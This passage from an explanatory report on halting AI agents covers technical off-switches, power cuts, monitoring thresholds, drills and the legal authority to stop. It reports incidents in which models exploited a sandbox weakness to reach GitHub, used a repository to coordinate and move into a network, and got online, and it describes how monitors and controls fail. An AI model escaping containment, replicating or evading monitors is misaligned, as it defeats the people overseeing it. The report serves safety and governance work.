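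Shutting down the servers ends the computation on them. In the Brown scenario, the data centre's staff could switch off the leased machines and leave other customers' machines running, if they knew which were which. If the operator refuses, a court can order it to act, but that takes time. The problem is harder if nobody can reach the operator, or if the agent has taken over the operator's own systems.

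### A data centre built to be cut off

An operator could prepare for this in advance. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose a hypervisor, a supervising layer between a model and the rest of the machine, with its own processor cores and memory that the model can't reach. The design has six isolation levels:

1. Standard: the model works under the system's ordinary restrictions.
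2. Probation: the hypervisor limits its inputs or outputs, or records more of them.
3. Severed: the model loses every channel to the outside but stays powered, so that investigators can examine it.
4. Offline: all the cores power down, and a mechanism physically disconnects the network and power cables.
5. Decapitation: the mechanism damages the cables, so that someone has to replace them before the model can run again.
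6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment.

Any three of the seven administrators can vote to tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. To prevent a tightening, a model would have to win over five administrators, the same number it would need to get the isolation relaxed. The lower threshold for tightening also makes it easier to act in an emergency at night. If each administrator is reachable half the time, independently of the others, at least three are available 77% of the time and at least five only 23%. The supervising cores and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, and if these stop, the system goes offline.

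Guillotine exists only as a design. Its voting rule lets any three administrators move to any tighter level, so three who are mistaken or malicious could burn down a data centre. It would make sense to require more votes for irreversible damage. The automatic response to a lost signal is more sensible, because it goes no further than a disconnection that people can undo. All of this depends on the operator agreeing to install the system, so Mickens and colleagues want regulation to require it for the riskiest models.

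### Chips that need a licence to run

A stop built into the processor wouldn't need the operator's help. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an AI chip in 2024 that works only with a valid "operating license". The think tank acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need hardening and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate.

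Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. It doesn't rely on an "off" signal, because no such signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet. The chip needs repeated permission to stay on instead, so the design fails closed. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each control some essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block works as follows:

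1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the operation it controls doesn't run.
2. The block generates a long random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to the body that authorises use.
3. That body signs a licence for that number with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and, if it is valid, adds to the allowance.
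5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops again.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The large number of blocks makes physical attacks harder, since an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the operations they control. Petrie estimates that each block needs at most about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari thinks this transistor budget is tight once designers add protection against attacks that disturb a circuit's voltage or measure its power use. But even if every block doubled in size, together they would use only 1% of the chip's transistors.

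Slowness is a bigger drawback. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down legitimate users, and an agent could keep working for that long after the authority stopped renewing them. Briefly cutting the power would end the delay, because every allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts, but somebody would have to do it. Petrie's design is also meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. Unlocking a few would do little to defeat that purpose, but a few might be enough to run an agent.

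No AI chip has such an off-switch today. The H100 already contains some of the parts, including keys fused in at the factory and a check that its firmware is genuine. Ansari notes that these features protect cloud customers from one another, but don't protect the chip from someone with physical access to it. Ansari also describes a RAND scheme in which a processor drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, and notes that Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. The review classes embedded off-switches as plausible but without a working prototype. It cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to become widespread, so a programme that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Petrie has proposed a firmware version for existing security hardware, which would be quicker to deploy but easier to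 defeat with a single well-aimed physical attack.

### Who would hold the keys?

Whoever controls the licences could switch off hospitals, banks and research laboratories along with a dangerous agent. Ansari regards this as a political problem that better engineering can't solve. A small group of chip-producing countries would hold control, and the United States has the most influence among them. Countries that import chips would resist giving a foreign government that power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, inspects nuclear facilities with their governments' consent and can't turn them off remotely. One proposal would require several governments to approve a licence together, but nobody has worked out the details. Petrie leaves open who should decide.

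Criminals and hostile states would also want the keys. A thief who copied them could issue unlimited licences, so the off-switch would no longer work. An attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign together, using different keys for different batches of chips, and storing encrypted backups in several places. More backups give better protection against destruction but also give a thief more places to look. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, raises the possibility that a misaligned AI system could use an off-switch to shut down other AI systems.

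These objections are stronger than the doubts about transistors. A licensing system for all advanced chips would create a single target whose failure could affect every data centre that uses them, and a stop might still take days. The system may be worth building for an international agreement to limit AI development, where a delay of days matters less. For the agent in the Brown scenario, switching off the leased machines would be quicker and disturb far fewer people.

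### Cutting the electricity

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. They call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best, and consider going to court the realistic option if companies won't act. They criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. A power cut would be most useful in a case like the one they consider, where a moderately dangerous agent runs on identifiable hardware. In a civilisational emergency, officials might quickly ignore the legal obstacles.

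The white paper identifies five ways a shutdown order can fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent is hard to locate because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Electricity use gives some indication, but Ansari notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

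Even if an order to cut electricity names the right address, backup power can keep the data centre running. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this happened after data centres lost their grid connection. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation by an engineering manager at the regional grid operator, PJM, reports that a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026, caused about 3,800 megawatts of demand to move to backup power. It was the largest such transfer PJM had experienced, after similar ones in July 2024 and February 2025. Backup power can also last several days, as it did at data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, after a substation fire in 2025 (Gottlieb, *Data Centers and Outages*).

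Cutting the grid supply to the building in the Brown scenario would therefore probably start its backup generators. Someone would then have to go inside and disconnect them, or wait for the fuel to run out. But a person who can get inside can turn off the agent's machines without a power cut. Cutting the supply from outside is most useful when the site has no working backup.

Some data centres barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports 12 projects, with a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts, that would get most of their power on site. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July 2026, diesel generators kept the site running.

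A sudden cut can also endanger the grid, which must constantly balance supply and demand. The transfer in July caused spikes in voltage and frequency, according to PJM, though Power Magazine reports that the wider system remained reliable. The margin is smaller in Texas, where the grid operator estimated that losing more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand at once would put the system at risk of failure, according to WSJ's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026). Few single sites draw that much, but disconnecting many at once could exceed it. Operators would have to cut them off in stages, which would give a capable agent time to move.

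Grid operators have so far wanted data centres' backup generators to run. In January 2026 PJM (2026) asked the US Department of Energy for an emergency order directing some customers to use their own generators, to help avert a power shortage. An official who tried to stop an agent by cutting grid power would have to contend with the same generators that grid operators rely on in a crisis.

### Copies out of reach

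All these measures act on particular machines, and a model is a file that can run on others. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. If an agent can do so faster than people can detect it and issue an order, they think shutting down its machines is unlikely to work.

Whether the copies die out depends on how fast responders switch them off and how fast they multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that responders take 6 hours to find and switch off each copy. If a copy starts a new one every 12 hours, it leaves half a successor on average, so 8 copies become 4, then 2, and soon die out. If it starts one every 4 hours, it leaves 1.5 successors, and 8 copies become 12, then 18. Cutting the response time to 3 hours would reduce that to 0.75 successors, and the copies would again die out.

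People can spread copies too. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and Ansari notes that nobody can recall or patch them afterwards. Stolen weights are just as hard to recover. A developer that delivers weights to a customer, as in the Brown scenario, can no longer shut the model down unless it keeps some control over the hardware. Chip licences would also stop a stolen copy, because they lock the processor whatever model it runs. But they wouldn't affect older chips, and an authority that didn't know which chips held the copy would have to refuse licences to everyone or let the copy run.

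*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how widely a model could spread before an off-switch became infeasible. That depends partly on the hardware the model needs, because there are few places to search for a model that runs only on a large cluster, while one that fits on an office computer could be almost anywhere. Once copies are running on machines that nobody involved in the stop controls, the organisations the agent tries to reach have to provide the remaining defences. A bank can refuse a revoked token without knowing which machine sent it, and a hospital can repair the flaw that let the agent in.

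## When should a stop be triggered, and what does a wrong stop cost?

Anyone with the power to stop an agent can mistakenly leave a dangerous one running or stop a healthy one. Avoiding one mistake usually makes the other more common, because early evidence is often ambiguous. For instance, an unfamiliar account number may belong to a thief or to a supplier that has changed banks.

### The stopping threshold

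Elementary decision theory shows how much evidence is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *L* the loss from not stopping a dangerous system, and *C* the cost of stopping a healthy one. Leaving the system running has an expected loss of *pL*, and stopping it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. Stopping is better when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

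*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a dangerous agent left running would cost a company $2 million, and fully stopping a healthy one would cost $20,000 in lost work. (These figures are invented.) The company should then stop an agent when the probability that it is dangerous reaches 20,000 / 2,020,000, or about 1%, even though about 99 out of 100 stops at that threshold would be unnecessary. For a pause that costs only $500, the threshold falls to about 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

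This simplified model treats danger as all or nothing and assumes that a stop prevents the whole loss. If half the damage is already done when the alarm comes, the threshold for a full stop roughly doubles, to 2%. The harm from a wrong stop also varies greatly. Stopping an agent that assigns ambulances when no dispatchers are ready to take over could do as much harm as the fault itself, which would raise the threshold to 50%. A company that prepares a manual fallback lowers *C*, so it can justify stopping on weaker evidence.

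### What an alarm means

The company also needs to estimate *p*, and an alarm from an accurate monitor can make *p* seem much higher than it is. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of dangerous runs but raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy ones. A million runs would divide as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 95 | 5 |
| Healthy runs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

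Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 (about 0.94%) are real, which is just below the 0.99% threshold for a full stop. Stopping every flagged run would prevent $190 million in losses but cost about $200 million in healthy runs. Pausing every flagged run would cost only about $5 million.

A pause also gives the company time for a second check. Suppose that, among the flagged runs, this check catches 90% of the dangerous ones, wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the first check. The right response then changes with each check's result.

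| Evidence so far | Chance of danger | Response the numbers justify |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | Let the agent run |
| First alarm | 0.94% | Pause it |
| Second check also finds a problem | 14.6% | Stop it fully |
| Second check finds nothing | 0.1% | Keep it paused and look again |

The result in the last row holds because a run that has set off one alarm is still about ten times as likely to be dangerous as an ordinary run, and another pause costs only $500. The first row also implies that any precaution that costs less than about $200 per run and prevents the loss is worth applying to every run from the start. A daily spending limit at the bank may well cost less than that.

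OpenAI's internal monitoring has a similar structure. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before any human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

False alarms can be much rarer than 1%. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real session reached the highest severity. A 1% false-alarm rate would have produced hundreds of thousands of alerts. But the low count doesn't show how many problems the monitors missed, and they did not run on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack.

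### Predicting trouble from a sequence

An agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable. *Pro2Guard* (2025), which describes a system for predicting such harm, gives the example of a household robot that picks up a metal knife, puts it in a microwave and switches the microwave on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case in which a model trained for long tasks spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI says it paused access to the model, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

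*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to predict a violation several steps ahead. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules use this record to assign one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The researchers counted how often agents had moved between levels in earlier runs, separately for four types of task. From these counts, the monitor calculates the chance that the agent will commit a violation within the next few steps, given its current level. If the chance is above a threshold, the monitor can block the action or pause for human approval. Dhodapkar and Pishori call the threshold a policy decision and would set it lower for a medical agent than for a coding assistant.

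The evaluation used 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment. The monitor was fitted to 285 runs and tested on the other 72, of which 38 contained a violation. It detected 36 of the 38 (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately detected only 52.6% of the runs with violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. With so few test runs, the monitor's true detection rate could plausibly be from 83% to 99%, and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 27%.

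A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without looking at what the agent did, would have done about as well as the monitor. It would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with only 6 of the other 157 runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the monitor gains by following the agent's steps. The software that labelled the runs also couldn't read the e-mails, so it could count an agent as having leaked personal details even if the agent had removed them all.

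More than half of the runs contained a violation, which makes alarms look far more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. If 1 run in 10,000 were dangerous and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about 0.08% of alarms would be correct. That probability would still justify a $500 pause, but not a full stop.

Some triggers don't require a probability estimate. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that OpenAI relied on an assessment it made at the start of the test, although a long task can create new risks as it runs. He thinks the operator should decide again after each change whether to continue the task, given the model's current abilities and tools. For the supplier agent, the company could require a review whenever the agent gains a credential or launches a new sub-agent.

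### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for breaking a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour. Under a rule it adopted after the July incident, OpenAI expects these responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to show that anything dangerous is happening, which makes sense when a pause causes little disruption and the possible loss is large.

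The two half-hours add up to an hour, so an agent that makes 2 tool calls a second could make 7,200 before the pause, even if everyone meets the deadline.

The rule responds to signals OpenAI had missed. On June 27 a security tool reported a port sweep, a search for ways into other machines on the network. Responders traced it to an evaluation in which agents were using the software repository as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity continued, and a week later it took the repository offline.

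The responders on June 27 understood much of what was happening, so better detection alone might not have changed their decision. Because the alert was not false, the new rule would have required a pause, but only if somebody had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI is therefore defining severity levels in advance. Its examples of behaviour that may require escalation include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries.

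OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company tested the monitoring on an incident it had already studied closely, so the monitoring may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

A deadline for people to act is not enough if the stop doesn't work. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes the September incident, in which the automatic shutdown failed less than five weeks after OpenAI announced the 30-minute rule on August 18.

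OpenAI's August plan included ending an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page, and its eventual goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems. In November it announced a central system for stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how the system works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Depending on the risk, the monitoring system either raises an alert or pauses the task directly. To stop a task, it sends the task's identifier to Control Room. When the task next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the task still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from permissions that this software has stored, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

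Control Room fails closed. If it crashes or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the research tasks it covers, which include all of OpenAI's work on frontier models. A single fault could therefore stop many tasks that were working properly.

### Why people don't press the button

The escalator accident at Davis station in February 2026 is discouraging because almost everything favoured a stop. The danger was visible, the stop button was marked, and nobody needed permission to press it. Perez reports that Steven McCluskey fell on the escalator shortly before five in the morning and that a transit employee stopped it at 5:21. Two riders tugged at him before walking on, so they weren't all indifferent, but none of them used the button.

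Training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high close to the runway. The Flight Safety Foundation has found that pilots do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though they know the rule and have practised the manoeuvre. But most unstable approaches still end in a normal landing, so pilots who continue usually face no consequences.

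The staff who watch an AI monitor can learn the same lesson. If the company in the example runs 1,000 agents a day, it gets about ten alarms a day, but only one is real every ten or eleven days, so someone who dismisses every alarm will be right about 99% of the time.

Fear of blame can make people even more reluctant to stop an agent. The company's threshold is 1% because the loss it fears is 100 times the cost of a wrong stop. But an engineer who expects the same reprimand for either mistake has a personal threshold of 50%, because *C* and *L* are equal for her. She will therefore let some agents run that the company would want stopped. Managers can narrow this gap by promising not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith, and by keeping that promise after an expensive false alarm.

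Perez found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 AI incidents he analysed. Where an agentic system could in principle have been stopped, the missing element was mostly the technical means to do so, so encouraging people to act is only part of the answer.

### Should a person or a machine decide?

An automatic stop is faster than a person, works at night and isn't delayed by fear of a reprimand. But it can act only on what its designers chose to measure. A person may know that a supplier really has changed banks, or that stopping an agent in the middle of a data transfer would corrupt the records. An attacker who learns what triggers an automatic stop can also set it off.

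Delay can be expensive, which is a good reason to let software pause an agent before anyone investigates. If a dangerous agent causes its $2 million of damage evenly over two hours, $500,000 of it occurs while people take 30 minutes to decide. With a 0.94% chance that the alarm is real, the expected cost of waiting is about $4,700, compared with $500 for an immediate pause. The company should therefore pause the agent first and investigate while it is paused. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, by contrast, the activity can continue while responders investigate. That order is defensible for a large training run if a pause costs more than the expected damage, but it makes little sense for an agent that can stop and resume cheaply.

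The argument depends on the pause being easy to end. OpenAI also monitors some customers' agents and can automatically stop a conversation if it detects a possible problem. It warns that this monitoring can flag legitimate activity, and its programming interface has no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so a false alarm is closer to a full stop than to a pause. Customers who rely on this system also need to check which kind of request their agent program uses, because some kinds can produce an alert but no automatic stop.

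Software can reasonably make stops that cause little disruption and can be reversed, while people decide on those that cause major disruption or can't be reversed. If nobody answers an alert, the agent should stay paused. People can still overrule the software, either to hold an agent or to release it, but releasing it should require more evidence than holding it.

### Choosing the least disruptive stop

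Once someone has decided to act, Feldgoise and colleagues advise finding the source of the incident, looking for the least disruptive measure or combination of measures that will halt the incident, identifying who controls those measures, and planning how to check that they worked.

The least disruptive way to stop an agent may not be the most reliable. Suppose a dangerous agent would cause a $2 million loss. Revoking its bank token would prevent 95% of that loss, and suspending its whole cloud account would prevent 99%. If the agent is actually healthy, revoking the token would cost $500 and suspending the account would cost $20,000. Suspending the account therefore saves an extra $80,000 if the agent is dangerous and costs an extra $19,500 if it isn't, so it is the better choice only if the chance of danger is above 19,500 / 99,500, or about 20%. Below that, it is better to revoke the token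 and keep investigating.

The final check is to confirm that the stop worked, which is easy to neglect in an emergency. For customers' agents, OpenAI's alerts include a field showing that the request was paused, but according to the guide, this confirms only that the system registered a block. The customer must check its own records to see whether the work stopped. If the finance manager revokes the bank token, somebody should confirm with the bank that it is refusing new payments. If payments continue, the narrow measure has failed and the company should take a wider one.

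### Drills and stopping times

A company can answer most of these questions before an incident by running drills, in which staff create a harmless fault, such as a test invoice with a wrong account number, and time how long the organisation takes to stop the agent. The people on call shouldn't know the date, because a drill they expect tests only the equipment, not their response.

The stopping time should run from the first wrong action to the last one that takes effect. Here is an invented result for the supplier agent.

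| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| The first wrong payment leads to an alarm | 2 minutes |
| Somebody reads the alarm | 6 minutes |
| That person decides to stop the agent | 4 minutes |
| The bank refuses the next payment | 20 seconds |
| Total | 12 minutes 20 seconds |

Cutting the last stage from 20 seconds to 2 would barely change the total, but an automatic pause when the alarm goes off would remove ten minutes. Published stopping times should be read with the same care, because Control Room's 35 seconds are counted only from the point when a person or software has decided to intervene.

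The company should record the slowest drills as well as the average. It should also vary the conditions, for instance by holding one drill at night, one while the usual administrator is on holiday, and one with the main stop command disabled. Twenty successful drills in a row would show only that the failure rate is probably below 14%, assuming the drills are independent and representative of real emergencies. Showing that it is probably below 5% would take 59 successful drills in a row.

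Few companies will interrupt a working payment system 59 times, so they also need less disruptive tests that they can run more often. OpenAI plans to use automated probes to check regularly that its controls work. The supplier agent's company could use a revoked token to send its bank a one-cent payment request every night, and raise an alarm if the bank accepts it. That test would catch a broken cutoff within a day, but the company would still need the human drills to check whether anyone answers the alarm.

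## Who has the legal power to order a stop?

The finance manager has the right to stop the supplier agent because it belongs to her company, but that right doesn't extend to the provider's servers, the bank's computers or another firm's agent, even if she knows the password. Stop authority, the recognised power to order a stop of a given scope, is separate from the technical ability to carry one out. It can come from ownership, a contract, a statute or a court order.

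### Being able to stop and being allowed to

The developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator control different points at which an agent can be stopped. Each acts under its own property rights and contracts, which may not permit everything its equipment can do. The state normally doesn't control any of these points, so it has to give orders to someone who does.

LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ shows how long it can take to settle whether a company may use a block it has already built. LinkedIn blocked hiQ's software from collecting data on its site. hiQ won an injunction against the block, and an appeals court twice upheld the injunction. It took LinkedIn more than five years to prevail, based on its user agreement, and the two companies settled. Perez expects disputes over whether a service may block an AI agent to start from cases like this. A bank that refuses its own customer's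 agent can at least rely on its contract with that customer.

An order can also bind a company without guaranteeing that the system it targets is stopped. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. But a model's weights are easy to copy, and the commission had to rely on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had complied.

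### Who stopped the system in 1,213 incidents

The 1,213 incidents that Perez analysed come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. He resolved their disagreements under a procedure he had registered in advance, which included judging some cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

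There was no stop in 972 of the cases, the roughly 80% already mentioned. In the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 were technical cutoffs that worked in real time, the closest thing to a kill switch.

Perez also examined what was missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority (506) or the technology (126) was missing. His example of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but the courts that heard challenges allowed its use to continue, and no other institution was responsible for suspending it.

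The table sorts the same 632 incidents in two ways, by type of harm and by how independently the system acted.

| | Legal authority missing | Technical capacity missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that only returned an output | 467 | 71 | 87% |
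| System that assisted a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row, which covers 35 incidents, is the most relevant to agents but has the least evidence behind it. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. Perez had not planned this breakdown in advance and calls it exploratory.

The database contains only reported incidents, and a company that quietly stops an agent before it does harm has little to report. The 80% figure therefore describes known failures and doesn't measure how often stopping works. The figure is similar among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, where the share without a stop was 82.6%.

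The categories are harder to defend. The two models' labels matched in 80% of cases for how an incident stopped, but in only 60% for whether a stop had been feasible. When Perez checked 24 difficult cases where the labels matched, he changed 5. Some of the boundaries also look arbitrary. A shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one colliding with a child, and this counted as no stop because the harm was already complete. Yet Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests counted as a stop, even though a car had already killed a pedestrian.

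The claim that law is the main gap depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez treated deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as a legal gap, since victims mostly lacked a right to have it removed. Someone could as easily call it a technical gap, because nobody can reliably screen such content beforehand. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical, the legal share of the 632 cases would fall from 80% to 41%. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows that the claim that law is the main gap overall is much less well supported than the finding that technology is the larger gap for physical harm and agentic systems.

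### Forty sets of rules

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. Seven contain a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Only the requirements in the EU AI Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. California's law, by contrast, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labels on AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

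The 40 include 13 state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting those as one law would change the proportion to 7 out of 28. Perez also left out laws on particular activities, such as driving, some of which give officials real power. In 2023, for example, California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

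California and New York require large developers to report certain incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring (New York's rules take effect in January 2027). Neither law gives the office that receives the report the power to interrupt the model.

The frameworks published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a dangerous model, but Perez found nothing in them about halting one already running. OpenAI has since built its Control Room for research work, which gives it the technical ability to halt a running model but doesn't legally oblige it to do so.

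### The rules in Europe, Korea and Vietnam

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 26(5), if a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, as well as the authorities. But the provider writes the instructions and knows the model best, so the deployer may have little basis for suspecting a risk.

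Neither rule applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. The official reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so some may never need a stop button. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. An agent that pays suppliers probably wouldn't need a stop button, because the high-risk category is meant for uses such as screening job applicants.

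Article 93 does apply, since enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Under the text on the Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. Perez notes that a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the word "request" is misleading. But the power covers only the model, so for the supplier agent it would be only an output stop.

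Korea has the most direct emergency power. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The developer, provider or user who receives the request must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown mechanism, so a company that never built one could plausibly claim good cause. The article dates from 2020, and a newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, still funds research into how to implement the shutdown. It is also unclear which agency should act when so many are entitled to.

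Vietnam divides the responsibilities more clearly. Under Article 12 of its Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help to resolve it. State agencies can themselves require a suspension, recall or reassessment, whether or not the company has failed to meet its duties. For systems already running when the law took effect, a temporary provision also lets the authorities act on a risk of serious harm before any incident.

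| Rule | Who may act | Trigger | Restart | Applies now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing the system | That person's judgement | Not covered | No |
| EU, Article 26(5) | The deployer, for its own use | Reason to consider that instructed use may present a risk | Not covered | No |
| EU, Article 93 | The European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Not covered | Yes |
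| Korea, Article 60 | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Not covered | Yes |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | The developer, the provider or a state agency | A serious incident | An agency may require reassessment, but the article sets no conditions for return | Yes |

Korea's trigger would not cover the wrong account number, because that error threatens only money. None of the five rules would help the finance manager get the provider, the cloud host and the bank to act together. Under the EU AI Act, the company with the duty to act may not be able to. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider, but the firm that built the system may still run the model.

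### How the US government stopped Fable 5

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 was not based on any law about stopping AI. According to Perez, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

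On June 12 the Commerce Department issued an export-control order suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so the order ended access for everyone.

The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, and it has not published the order. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

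Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the method, and the government checked the fix. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, 19 days after the order. These steps were close to what a good restart procedure would require, but no statute required them. Customers whose agents depended on Fable 5 had no formal part in the decision to stop access or the decision to restore it.

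That same month, OpenAI delayed a model under protest at the government's request. The request was based on voluntary agreements. An executive order on AI signed a week before the Fable 5 directive stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

### Bills and orders in the United States

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced by Representative Ted Lieu on July 23, 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down its technology after a defined incident. The developer would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records. The bill would also require developers above a threshold of computing and revenue to maintain the ability to stop their systems.

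According to Perez, a developer could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. It could then go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming. It also applies only after an incident, which may be too late for an agent that acts quickly.

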